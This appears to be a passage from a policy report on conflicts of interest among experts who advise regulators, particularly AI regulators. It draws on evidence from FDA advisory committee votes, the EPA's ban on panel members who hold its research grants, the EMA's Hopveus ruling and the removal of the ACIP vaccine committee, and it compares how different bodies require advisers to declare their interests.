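A government that cannot hire enough experts could require or persuade developers to pay for outside checks. In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to set up internal safety teams. Reuters reported the auditor deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

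Auditors avoid several problems of public hiring. An auditing firm can match industry salaries, employ people of any nationality and send a team within weeks, and the taxpayer does not pay for it. Auditors also have more time than volunteers and must finish the work under contract. A team that spends a month in a company's offices can inspect its security more thoroughly than a professor who reads its documents in their spare time.

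The drawback is that the company being checked is also the customer. An auditor who writes a harsh report may not get next year's contract, and a developer can look for a firm with a reputation for leniency. An evaluator who relies on a developer for access to its models faces similar pressure, but an auditor also depends on the developer for income. Even if no auditor lies, competition for contracts could turn the careful advisers in the earlier calculation into lenient ones.

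The American timetable adds to this concern, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check. An audit of internal controls may also show only whether a company followed its own procedures, not whether its model is dangerous.

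A regulator could keep most of the advantages by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer a fee. The auditor would then have to satisfy the regulator to be hired again. The Commission can already do part of this under Article 92 of the AI Act by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model. It would have to check their other clients, because a firm that audits a developer for the Commission may want to sell services to that developer later.

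Even when a regulator chooses its auditor well, somebody has to judge the auditor's report. If the audit finds that a model is safe and a safety organisation disagrees, an official without technical colleagues will struggle to tell who is right, as she did with the virologist and the engineer. Auditors can replace many of the people who would run tests for a regulator, but the regulator still needs a few people who can tell whether a test was any good.

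## Whether financial ties change advice: evidence from US drug committees

A regulator will take some outside advice however many specialists it hires, so it needs to know how much a financial tie changes that advice. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its committees of outside experts vote in public, and for decades the agency has announced at least some of the members' financial interests at meetings. Researchers can therefore compare how members with and without a tie to a company voted on the same drug.

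### How an FDA committee works

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, for fields such as cancer drugs and medical devices. The two that deal with opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). A committee may also have a non-voting industry representative, who is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner said the agency would remove these representatives wherever the law allowed.

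Standing members serve for up to four years, and the FDA adds temporary members who know about the drug under discussion. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings. The median number of members was 15, and about half of all participants were temporary. Most members are doctors or researchers with jobs elsewhere. The FDA normally pays them for meeting days and covers their travel, so they are not strictly volunteers.

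Before each meeting, members report their investments, consulting, grants and other links to the topic on a confidential form, along with the financial interests of their spouses and children. If FDA staff find a conflict of interest, they exclude the member or, if they need her expertise and she meets the legal criteria, seek a waiver. For 17 meetings on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations. Members were recused 15 times, and the agency granted one waiver, to someone who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing companies. In seven cases, it also let a member take part despite a relationship that might make them look partial.

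A meeting usually lasts a day. The *sponsor*, the company that wants to sell the drug, presents its data, and FDA staff present their own analysis. Members of the public can speak. The committee then discusses questions from the FDA, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and often votes on them.

Until 2007, members voted one after another, so the last to vote knew how the others had voted. They now vote simultaneously and explain their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change.

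### How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA makes the final decision and may disregard the committee. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared the recommendations from 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with what the agency did next. The FDA departed from the recommendation in 83 cases (22%). In 62 of these it was stricter than its advisers, mostly by not approving new products they had supported. In the other 21 it was more lenient. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that 12 of those 21 concerned safety measures, such as a new label warning.

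Committees with conflicts of interest were no more likely than other committees to disagree with the FDA. That could mean that the conflicts had little effect on recommendations, or that they had an effect and FDA staff did not correct for it.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict the earlier finding that the FDA is usually stricter than its committees. The agency acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes (88%) taken at meetings from 2010 to 2021. But it approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees voted against, and failed to approve only five of the 147 they supported.

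The main reason for the difference is how long the researchers tracked the FDA's decisions. Zhang and her colleagues counted what the FDA did within a year, whereas Daval's team followed each drug until November 2022. By then some companies had produced new evidence. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, approval came a median of 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. When Daval's team counted only the first year, the agency had followed 85% of favourable votes on new drugs and 88% of unfavourable ones.

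This high level of agreement does not prove that the advisers persuaded the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have predicted what the agency was already going to do, or that the agency may have organised the committee to favour the decision it wanted. The FDA also chooses when to consult advisers, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

### How members with ties vote

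Peter Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its secrecy about advisers' interests. For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie and colleagues read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings, but the FDA rarely excluded anyone.

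Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, and 34 of those votes were unanimous, so they couldn't be used to compare members. In the rest, members with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely in relative terms (for example, 55% against 50%) to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to support the drug, even though the competitor would presumably have preferred it to fail.

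Lurie's team checked this with a simulation. For each member with a tie, a computer drew a random vote, with the probability of a yes set to the share of untied members at the same meeting who had voted yes. After 100,000 repetitions, the team expected about 30 favourable votes from members with ties to competitors. The actual number was 36, slightly more than chance would easily explain. The team found no significant difference for ties to the sponsor or for all ties together.

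The team had only 11 meetings it could use to study ties to the sponsor, the kind that worries critics most. Its estimate for members with these ties ranged from 61% less likely to 39% more likely to support the drug, so the team could not rule out a substantial bias in either direction.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher, used far more data in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), which analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

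According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting favourably that members without ties had. If members without ties were evenly split, about 60% of those tied only to the sponsor would vote yes. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds, or about 83% voting yes on the same assumption. Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it were also more likely to vote favourably.

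Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had odds only 1.16 times as high as untied members, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pham-Kanter concluded that members with exclusive ties were biased but the others were not, which would matter to anyone who wants to balance interests. But a rough calculation from her published figures suggests that chance could also explain the gap between 1.49 and 1.16, so the two groups may not really differ. She also tested many kinds of tie, which makes it more likely that some apparent differences are accidental. The result for advisory boards is harder to dismiss, because a difference that large would rarely occur by chance.

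#### Studies that found no effect

Several other studies found no clear link between financial ties and votes. The FDA commissioned the research firm ERG to extend Lurie's analysis to 2001–2008. ERG found no statistically significant relationship, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund.

Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021) found no link between financial ties and voting in 476 votes cast at Food and Drug Administration committee meetings on drugs for digestive diseases between 1998 and 2018. But members with a tie to the sponsor cast only 33 of these votes. Their odds of voting yes could plausibly have been anywhere from about half to more than twice those of other members. Pham-Kanter's estimate of 1.49 times lies well inside that range, so the study does not contradict hers.

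Khan and colleagues also cite two studies that found no association, one of cancer drug meetings from 2000 to 2014 and one of all FDA committees from 2008 to 2014. They suggest that stricter rules may have reduced the industry's influence over time. If so, Pham-Kanter's figures, which mostly come from before 2008, may overstate the effect of the ties the FDA allows today.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found "little significant evidence" that members voted for their own financial benefit. Members' level of expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted their votes better. This supports critics of safety organisations who say a cause can sway an adviser as much as money can, although patient advocates on drug committees are not much like AI researchers.

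Together, the studies suggest that an ordinary tie has little or no effect, but that a close tie to only the sponsor, such as a seat on its advisory board, may have a large one.

### Why a biased vote seldom changes the result

Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, estimated the average effect of a tie to the sponsor at about ten percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. She said the chance of a favourable vote rose from 50% to 85% for members who advised the sponsor or had an ownership stake.

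Imagine a panel of 12 in which three members have ties only to the sponsor, and the drug needs seven yes votes. If each tie had the average effect, the three would together add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 yes votes per meeting, or about three over ten meetings. An extra yes changes the result only if exactly six of the other 11 members vote yes. If each of those 11 is equally likely to vote yes or no, that happens about 23% of the time, so the ties would change the outcome at roughly 7% of meetings (0.3 × 0.23).

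| Ties of the three members | Extra favourable votes expected | Chance of at least seven votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39% |
| Average tie to the sponsor alone | 0.3 | 46% |
| Advisory role or ownership stake | 1.05 | 64% |

Even this overstates the effect at most meetings, because ties are most likely to change the result when a panel is evenly divided. If each untied member has an 80% chance of voting yes, the drug already has a 98% chance of winning the vote, and three members with average ties would add only about one percentage point. The calculation also assumes that members vote independently, but they have all seen the same data and heard the same discussion, so lopsided votes are more common than it implies.

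Lurie's team found the same pattern in real meetings. When they recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts, the drug's margin usually got worse, but the majority position never changed. A worse margin alone is not evidence of bias, because if a committee votes 10 to 2 for a drug, removing three typical members will probably shrink the margin whatever their ties.

The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the FDA took the unchanged outcomes as proof that the agency's conflict rules were working. It also reported that no result at any of the 221 meetings would have changed, but Lurie's team had been able to test only 76. The team thought even a small bias was unacceptable and argued that a court would never tolerate it in a juror.

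Financial ties have probably decided a few important votes. In 2005 a committee reviewed the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie's team described the case but could not include it in their analysis, because it fell outside the period they studied and the FDA did not class it as a meeting about a specific product.

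In 2021 the cancer committee voted on whether six approved uses of three drugs should continue. Members with waivers supported the drugs more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for members without conflicts. One of the six results would have been different without the members who had waivers, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

Reporters are more likely to examine controversial meetings, so these two cases do not show how often financial ties decide a vote. But a regulator needs outside advice most when the decision is close, which is also when one or two biased votes can change the result.

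### Whether the payments cause the votes

Companies choose whom to pay, so financial ties among FDA advisers are not randomly assigned. Companies may prefer experts who already agree with them. A cardiologist who believes in a new type of heart drug is an obvious recruit for the maker's advisory board, and she is more likely than a sceptic to accept. She might have voted for the drug even if the company had never paid her.

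The large effect of advisory-board seats fits either explanation. Regular meetings with a company may change an expert's mind, but a company also has reason to choose its advisers carefully. Lurie's odd result for competitors fits the second explanation better. His team suggested that a tie to any drug company might reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry. However, Pham-Kanter found no such pattern for competitors in her larger sample, so Lurie's result may have been due to chance.

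Which safeguard would work depends on whether financial ties change advice. If shares in a company make an adviser more lenient, she can sell them. If the company sought her out because she was already lenient, ending the tie would not change her vote, and the regulator would have to find someone else or add a sceptic.

Other problems could make the measured effect smaller than the real one. The FDA screens members before they vote, so people with the most serious conflicts are mostly missing from the studies. Members also report their own interests, and may leave some out.

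The voting studies also do not capture every indirect tie. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy organisation that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the organisation had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Earlier researchers may have counted people like these as having no ties. If such ties affect votes, counting them this way would have made members with and without ties look more alike than they were.

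Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently. The effect of the money would be hard to separate from the patients' own interests, because a patient with a serious disease has a strong reason to want a new drug regardless of who funds her organisation.

### Influence on the discussion

Voting records also don't show what members do before they vote. Suppose a member with a tie to the sponsor persuades three colleagues without ties to support a drug. Comparing the votes of members with and without ties would then show a smaller difference than if she had persuaded nobody, even though her tie had affected more votes.

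Lurie's team looked for this by checking whether drugs did better at meetings where more members had conflicts, and found that they did not. But the sample was small, and the team could not adjust for other influences on the vote, such as a forceful chair. Audrey Zhang, discussing her own study, told Brennan that a single yes-or-no result does not record when members "express hesitation" about their votes.

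The discussion probably matters. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that after members began to vote simultaneously, they covered more topics, asked each other more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. These changes explained most of the fall in unanimous votes. The drugs that committees recommended after the change were also less likely to be withdrawn later or to need the FDA's most serious warning. However, Congress tightened the rules on conflicts of interest in the same year as the voting change, so simultaneous voting may not be the only cause.

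Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model based on transcripts from 2007 to 2020. In the model, members start with different views about how bad it would be to approve a harmful drug or reject a good one. They update their beliefs as the company and FDA staff answer questions, and vote when enough of them want to end the discussion. The model implied that halving or eliminating the discussion would usually make recommendations much less accurate. Replacing the members with government scientists or people from top research institutions would help some committees and harm others.

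Members of the public who speak at committee meetings can shape the discussion too. Of those who spoke between 2015 and 2023, 43% reported a conflict of interest, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* meetings. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* (2025) reports that most speakers supported approval. Some drug companies pay for patients to travel to the meetings.

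Some people want the committees to stop voting because they think the discussion is more useful to the FDA than the vote count. Lurie, who later worked at the agency, opposed this in testimony for CSPI (2024). In the same testimony, he described the relationship he had found between conflicts and votes as "small". Without recorded votes, outsiders would find it much harder to look for bias.

### What carries over to AI regulators

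An FDA adviser who exaggerates a drug's benefits does so in front of staff who have analysed the company's clinical trials. The law requires the company to provide that evidence, and the agency has enough experts to reject the committee's advice, as it did in the 62 cases where it was stricter than the committee. The AI Office has far fewer specialists. AI also has no equivalent of a standard clinical trial, and much of the evidence on models comes from tests that developers designed.

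Advisers on AI therefore have to rely more on their own judgement, and officials are less able to notice when that judgement is skewed. So a financial tie of the same strength would probably do more damage at an AI regulator than at the FDA. But nobody has measured this, and the FDA studies cannot show how much larger the effect would be.

The small number of leading AI developers adds to the problem. They compete with one another, so a tie to any of them is relevant to most decisions about advanced models. A bias like the one that adds 0.3 votes at a single drug meeting could push an AI panel in the same direction for years.

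Whether an expert's ties to several companies cancel out depends on the kind of decision. When a committee votes on one company's drug, its competitors may gain from a rejection, so an expert with ties to both sides has conflicting loyalties. When a panel advises on how much testing every AI developer must do, all the developers save money if the answer is "less", so each tie gives an expert another reason to be lenient. This is a reason, besides the statistical doubts, for a regulator not to infer from Pham-Kanter's results that the loyalties of evaluators who have worked for several developers will cancel out.

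The COX-2 meeting is the closest parallel in the FDA evidence to writing general AI rules, because it dealt with several companies' products at once. It also produced an unusually large gap between members with and without ties. A single meeting proves little, but this one gives AI regulators a reason to be at least as careful about ties when they write general rules as when they judge one model.

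Kanter identified ownership and advisory roles as the ties with the strongest effect. However, the automatic ban for the EU's Scientific Panel covers paid work for AI providers but not shares in them.

A few members with shares would probably make little difference to a vote of the whole panel. If six of the 60 had an average tie to a developer, the expected shift would be 0.6 votes. A tie matters more for the three members who read a company's confidential documents for the rest. One of them could leave out an unfavorable test result or understate it, and the others would then vote based on that account. The FDA studies measured how people voted, so they give little reason to think a tie is harmless when the expert who has it writes the draft.

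## What happens when experts with ties are barred

Several health and environmental agencies have barred advisers because of their ties. The agencies' experience helps test two common warnings about such bans: that too few good experts will be left, and that politicians will use the rules to remove advisers they dislike.

### The ban on grant holders at the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets limits on pollution, had 22 advisory committees in 2017. That October Scott Pruitt, its head under President Trump, barred anyone with a current EPA research grant from serving on any of them. He exempted state, tribal and local government bodies that received EPA money.

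Pruitt wrote that such grants could create "the appearance or reality of potential interference" with a member's independence. By the agency's count, members of three major panels had received about $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving, according to The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels*. His worry had some basis, because a scientist who needs the EPA to renew a large grant has a reason to stay on good terms with its officials.

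But Pruitt did not extend the ban to people paid by industry. A university toxicologist with an EPA grant could not serve, while a toxicologist employed by a chemical company could, subject to the ordinary ethics rules, which are fairly generous to company employees. *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), a ruling on the ban by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, quotes an exemption for special government employees on advisory committees. It lets them work on a matter if the matter affects their employer only as one member of a whole class. For example, a chemist whose company is developing an AIDS vaccine may advise on standards for all AIDS vaccine trials.

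The exemption also makes section 208, the criminal law on conflicts of interest, less strict for AI advisers. An OpenAI engineer could probably advise NIST without a waiver on tests that apply to every developer, if her job was her only financial interest and the tests did not affect OpenAI differently from its competitors.

Before 2017, the EPA's peer review handbook stated that winning a grant in open competition should generally raise no question about a scientist's ability to give independent advice on other projects. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) reports that former officials who opposed the ban in court argued that grant holders were likely to be leaders in their fields because competition for grants was so stiff. The EPA also directs its grants towards new environmental problems, so recipients may be among the few people who know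 much about them.

#### Fewer academics on the panels

The share of academics on the Science Advisory Board, which advises the EPA on the science behind its rules, fell sharply after the change of president in January 2017. GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) compared this drop with the change over the same period after two earlier inaugurations.

| Date | Members from universities | Share |
|---|---|---|
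| January 2009 | 33 of 40 | 83% |
| March 2010 | 32 of 39 | 82% |
| January 2013 | 40 of 49 | 82% |
| April 2014 | 37 of 51 | 73% |
| January 2017 | 36 of 47 | 77% |
| March 2018 | 22 of 44 | 50% |

The share of academics fell even more steeply on the Board of Scientific Counselors, which advises the EPA on its research, from 11 of 17 members to three of 15. Industry members rose from one to three, and government members from three to six.

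The grant ban was only one cause of these changes. Some members had reached the end of their terms, and Pruitt also asked for faster rotation, more state and local officials, and members from more parts of the country. The EPA told GAO that it had deliberately cut the academic share of the Science Advisory Board because 77% was too much for one group. Pruitt had said the ban would make members more independent, but the agency defended the resulting membership as better balanced.

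The EPA also seems to have enforced the ban unevenly. The ban applied to all 22 committees, but records released in a lawsuit suggest the administration focused on the two panels that most concerned Republican lawmakers. People with industry ties took some of the seats academics had held, according to E&E News' *Uneven enforcement follows Pruitt edict on science panels*.

Meanwhile, the agency skipped some of its ordinary checks. GAO reviewed 74 financial disclosure forms from advisers and found that no ethics official had signed and dated 17 of them to confirm that the adviser complied with the rules. For 20 appointments to the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, the files lacked the usual document in which staff explain whom they recommend and why. GAO did not examine whether any of the advisers actually had a conflict of interest.

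#### The court rulings

A federal court in New York threw out the ban on 15 April 2020 and refused to let the EPA keep it while looking for a better justification, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. The ban had lasted almost two and a half years. The court did not order the EPA to reopen any panel's membership, so scientists who had lost their seats did not automatically get them back.

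Six days later, the D.C. Circuit also ruled against the EPA. The judges objected that the agency had reversed its policy without mentioning its earlier view that grant holders could give independent advice, or considering that it might be excluding the people it had judged good enough to fund. They did not decide whether grants bias advisers or whether the ban had shrunk the pool of experts. They wrote that the EPA could still exclude grant holders if it explained why.

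### The FDA's limit on waivers

Congress chose a milder approach for the FDA. In 2007, after controversies such as the vote on COX-2 painkillers, it limited how often the agency could grant waivers to advisers with conflicts of interest. The limit fell each year until 2012, when the share of advisers attending meetings with waivers could be no more than 75% of the 2007 share.

The FDA went further than Congress required. In 2008 it adopted guidance that generally excluded anyone with conflicting financial interests totaling more than $50,000, and it granted far fewer waivers than the law allowed. Drug companies and some patient groups complained that the rules were leaving seats empty, and Congress repealed the limit on waivers in 2012.

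The limit on waivers is very unlikely to have caused the vacancies, because the FDA never came close to reaching it. Waivers also stayed rare after Congress repealed the limit, at least at the opioid meetings that GAO reviewed. The agency's stricter guidance may have contributed to the vacancies, and so may the paperwork, which puts off even experts with nothing to hide.

Some evidence suggests that excluding people with conflicts leaves committees with less expertise. ERG, the research firm that later studied committee votes for the FDA, found in 2007 that advisers with conflict-of-interest waivers tended to have more relevant expertise than those who did not need one. But the tighter rules do not seem to have made the committees' advice much worse. The drugs they recommended after 2007 were less likely to be withdrawn later, though simultaneous voting may have helped.

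The FDA's 2025 plan to remove industry representatives from its advisory panels is unlikely to change many results, because these representatives have no vote. They are also the advisers whose industry ties are easiest to see. The FDA cannot remove them all, because the law requires an industry representative on the panels that review drugs and medical devices.

### The European Medicines Agency after the Hopveus ruling

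The European Medicines Agency tightened its rules after the Hopveus case (*D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, C-291/22 P), in which the court overturned a refusal to approve a treatment for alcohol dependence because an expert had worked on a possible rival drug. A lower court had read the agency's old policy as allowing someone running a company's trial to join the expert group discussing the same drug, as long as they left before the final deliberations and the vote. Under the same reading, a consultant on one drug could help assess its rival, unless they led the group.

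The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reading for rival drugs. The lower court had decided that the two drugs did not compete, because one was for people who wanted to drink less and the other for people who wanted to stop. The Court of Justice disagreed, pointing out that a doctor might switch a patient from one to the other as the patient's symptoms changed. AI developers could have a similar argument about whether a model for programmers competes with a general chatbot, since many customers could use either.

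The ruling came more than three and a half years after the Commission's refusal. It did not put the drug on the market, and the judges had no power to consider new evidence on whether the drug worked. The conflict of interest therefore led to years of delay and left the medical question unsettled.

The same court had also shown that a regulator need not bar experts over every tie. An earlier judgment had annulled the refusal of a cancer drug because of two experts' alleged conflicts of interest. The court set that judgment aside in June 2023, as Baker McKenzie's *The Court of Justice of the EU Issues Judgment* (2023) describes. The main question was whether a university hospital that develops cell therapies counts as a drug company. If it did, the agency could lose many of the doctors who know most about treating a disease. The EU's ban on employees of AI providers raises the same problem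 for professors whose university has released a model.

The agency's new policy, in force since May 2025, responds to both judgments. Experts the agency consults only occasionally must now follow the same rules as committee members. People who run a company's trial and those who only work on it as investigators face the same restrictions. The agency also has new rules for experts at research organisations. These rules matter most when the organisation makes medicines or applies for their approval.

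A ruling of this kind can create a lot of work, as it did with the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi. After the agency threw out its neurology experts' advice, it had to arrange another meeting. It recommended against approval in July 2024, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Eisai and Biogen to seek re-examination of the negative EMA opinion*. The manufacturers asked for a re-examination, and in November the agency reversed its recommendation. The Commission then asked whether new information affected the new opinion, and the agency confirmed that opinion in February 2025. The experts' conflicts of interest explain only the first part of this delay, when the agency had to arrange another meeting.

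### Whether enough experts remain

The European Medicines Agency (2026) had 5,276 registered medicines experts at the end of 2025. When the stricter policy took effect, only four members of its committees and other groups had interests incompatible with membership. All four gave up those interests and stayed.

The number of experts with indirect interests rose from 403 to 971 in a year, mainly because experts must now declare a job at a university, hospital or other research organisation. Such a job rarely restricts what they can do, because these organisations seldom apply to have a drug approved. Of the 484 places on the agency's ten main committees and task forces, 311 were held by people who had declared no interests, and another 104 by people whose only declared interest was a job of this kind. The holders of the remaining 69 places, or 14%, had declared some other interest.

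These figures do not count good candidates who never applied because of the rules, or show how often the agency had to settle for its second choice at a particular meeting. The agency is still monitoring whether it can get the expertise it needs. It has an advantage because many of its committee members work for national drug regulators, whereas few European countries have comparable staff for advanced AI.

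Ties are more common among the agency's experts on medical devices. Of these 186 experts, 51 (27%) had a direct interest, such as consultancy work or shares. On the medicines bodies, the holders of 17 of the 484 places (4%) had one. The two groups work under different policies, so the comparison is rough. But people who understand a device have often helped a manufacturer to develop or test it, and the same is true of many people who understand advanced AI models.

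A field can also have many experts without ties but very few who can advise on one question. Lexis+, a legal information service, expects the Hopveus ruling to cause particular difficulty in rare diseases, where there are few well-qualified experts and most work with drug companies. An AI regulator could probably find plenty of people without ties to advise on cybersecurity in general. It would find far fewer who know how a given developer trains its newest model, and might have to hear some people with ties as expert witnesses instead.

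The EPA has had no obvious shortage of candidates for its clean air committee. In 2025 there were 64 nominees for seven seats, or about nine per seat, though not all will have been suitable (Reilly 2025, *Zeldin to choose new slate of air advisers*). When the agency filled the seats in March 2026, it picked no academic researchers, who usually make up most of the committee (Reilly and Guillén 2026, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*). Many academics had been nominated, so a lack of candidates cannot explain their absence.

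### How the EPA's panels changed with each president

On 31 March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's head of the EPA, dismissed everyone on the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee and invited them to reapply. In its announcement, EPA (2021) blamed the grant ban, the closure of specialist panels on air pollution, and the missed steps GAO had found in the appointment process. Under Trump, the board and the committee had gained more members with ties to industry and with views outside the scientific mainstream, according to E&E News' *Decks cleared*.

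Regan's reasons were better documented than Pruitt's, but his remedy was broader, because he dismissed members whether or not anything had been wrong with their own appointments. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Michael Regan on Science Advisory Boards* (2021) objected that he had fired more than 40 people, whereas an earlier dispute had been about members who were just not given a second term. Winter's *EPA Purges Trump Administration's Science Advisors* reports that by June Regan had refilled the clean air committee and two of the members he had dismissed were back.

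In January 2025, days into Trump's second term, the EPA dismissed both panels again. In an email quoted in The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*, the acting head echoed Regan by calling the dismissals a "reset" and saying that they emphasised the two panels' importance to the agency's mission. The EPA later said it wanted to reverse the "politicization" of the panels under Biden.

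The clean air committee then had no members for about 13 months, and the Science Advisory Board had none for almost 15. The new board has 37 members, of whom 21 come from universities and five from industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). The academic share, 57%, is higher than under Pruitt's ban, but that share is a poor guide to which way a panel leans. E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board* reports that the board also includes two employees of the chemical manufacturer Chemours and a prominent critic of mainstream climate science.

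An agency can also silence a panel by not filling its seats. The last terms on the EPA's committee on children's health ended in February 2026, and the agency had not appointed successors by the end of September, according to *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026). The committee had not met for over a year. Its volunteer members had sent the agency recommendations more than 100 times.

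### The removal of the vaccine committee

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends who should get which vaccines. He gave his reasons in the Wall Street Journal, writing that the committee had "persistent conflicts of interest" and had become little more than a "rubber stamp". He did not identify a rule that each of the 17 had broken.

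The committee's records give Kennedy's argument little support. Genevieve Kanter and her colleagues reported in JAMA in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict of interest had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy had earlier claimed that 97% of members had conflicts, but that figure was the share of disclosure forms with something missing, taken from a 2009 inspector general's report on several committees. The report did find real failings, including potential conflicts that officials had not resolved, but it covered 2007.

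Experts can be biased without having a declared conflict. Doctors who have spent their careers promoting vaccination may share a view of its benefits without taking any company's money, and Kennedy's "rubber stamp" complaint was partly about this. But his replacements were not neutral either. They included several well-known critics of vaccines or vaccination policy, and at least two had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. One of the first eight people he chose withdrew during the review of their finances.

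In December 2025 the committee's new members voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, leaving the decision to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended 13 of the appointments and the new committee's votes. He found that the government had probably broken the law requiring a fair balance of views on advisory committees.

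### Rules that are harder to misuse

Regan and his successors did not need a conflict-of-interest rule to dismiss the EPA's panels, because American advisers normally serve at the pleasure of the official who appoints them. Such a rule gives a government a more respectable reason for dismissing advisers, and can also keep the same kind of people from being appointed later. Opponents of exclusion are therefore right that these rules can be misused, but a regulator without one would be just as exposed to a purge.

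A rule that counts only some ties can tilt a panel. An AI regulator could copy Pruitt by barring anyone whose research a safety foundation had paid for, while letting employees of AI developers serve. Officials could present this as a defence of independence, and it would remove many of the people who test models for a living. Barring everyone with a tie to a developer while ignoring foundation money would tilt the panel the other way. The rule would be harder to misuse if it covered both kinds of money and officials had to explain any difference in treatment, as the American judges required of the EPA.

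It also helps to judge each expert's ties against the matter under discussion. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations, and its committee minutes record who had to stay out of which discussion. Under that system, a politician who wanted to remove a whole committee would have to explain what was wrong with each member, which Kennedy never had to do.

Repeated purges of advisers can damage a regulator's credibility in court. Courts reviewing air pollution limits have given great weight to advice from the EPA's clean air committee. Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer's commentary, asks whether courts will continue to do so now that membership has become "something of a political football". The AI Office will need similar credibility when a developer challenges one of its decisions.

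The EU's Scientific Panel is also vulnerable to this problem. The Commission appointed all 60 members at once for renewable two-year terms, so most of the terms will presumably end together in 2028. The Commission could then replace much of the panel by not renewing members' terms, without accusing anyone of a conflict of interest. Staggered terms would make such a replacement slower and easier to notice.

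## Whether disclosing interests protects the regulator

Regulators that accept experts with ties to AI companies nearly always ask them to declare those ties, and in some cases the declaration is the only automatic safeguard. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* reports that a draft of the panel's rules would have barred members from having "financial or other interests" in an AI provider. The final rules require members to declare shares in a developer but do not automatically ban them from owning those shares.

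### What advisers declare

| Advisers | What they declare | Who receives and checks it | Published? | When updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel members | Jobs, unpaid posts and research support over five years; larger shareholdings; patents; public positions; interests of close family | AI Office, which also looks at public information | Yes, during the member's term | Before appointment and after any change |
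| Chairs of the Code of Practice | Any direct or indirect interest related to the Code | AI Office, when choosing the chairs | Optional | No stated rule |
| Special advisers to the Commission | Outside activities and interests | Commission, before appointment | Not in full; the Commission withheld its assessment of its AI envoy | At appointment |
| US special government employees | Investments, jobs and other financial links, including those of close family | The agency's ethics officials | Usually not, though some senior advisers' filings and waivers are public | At appointment and reappointment |
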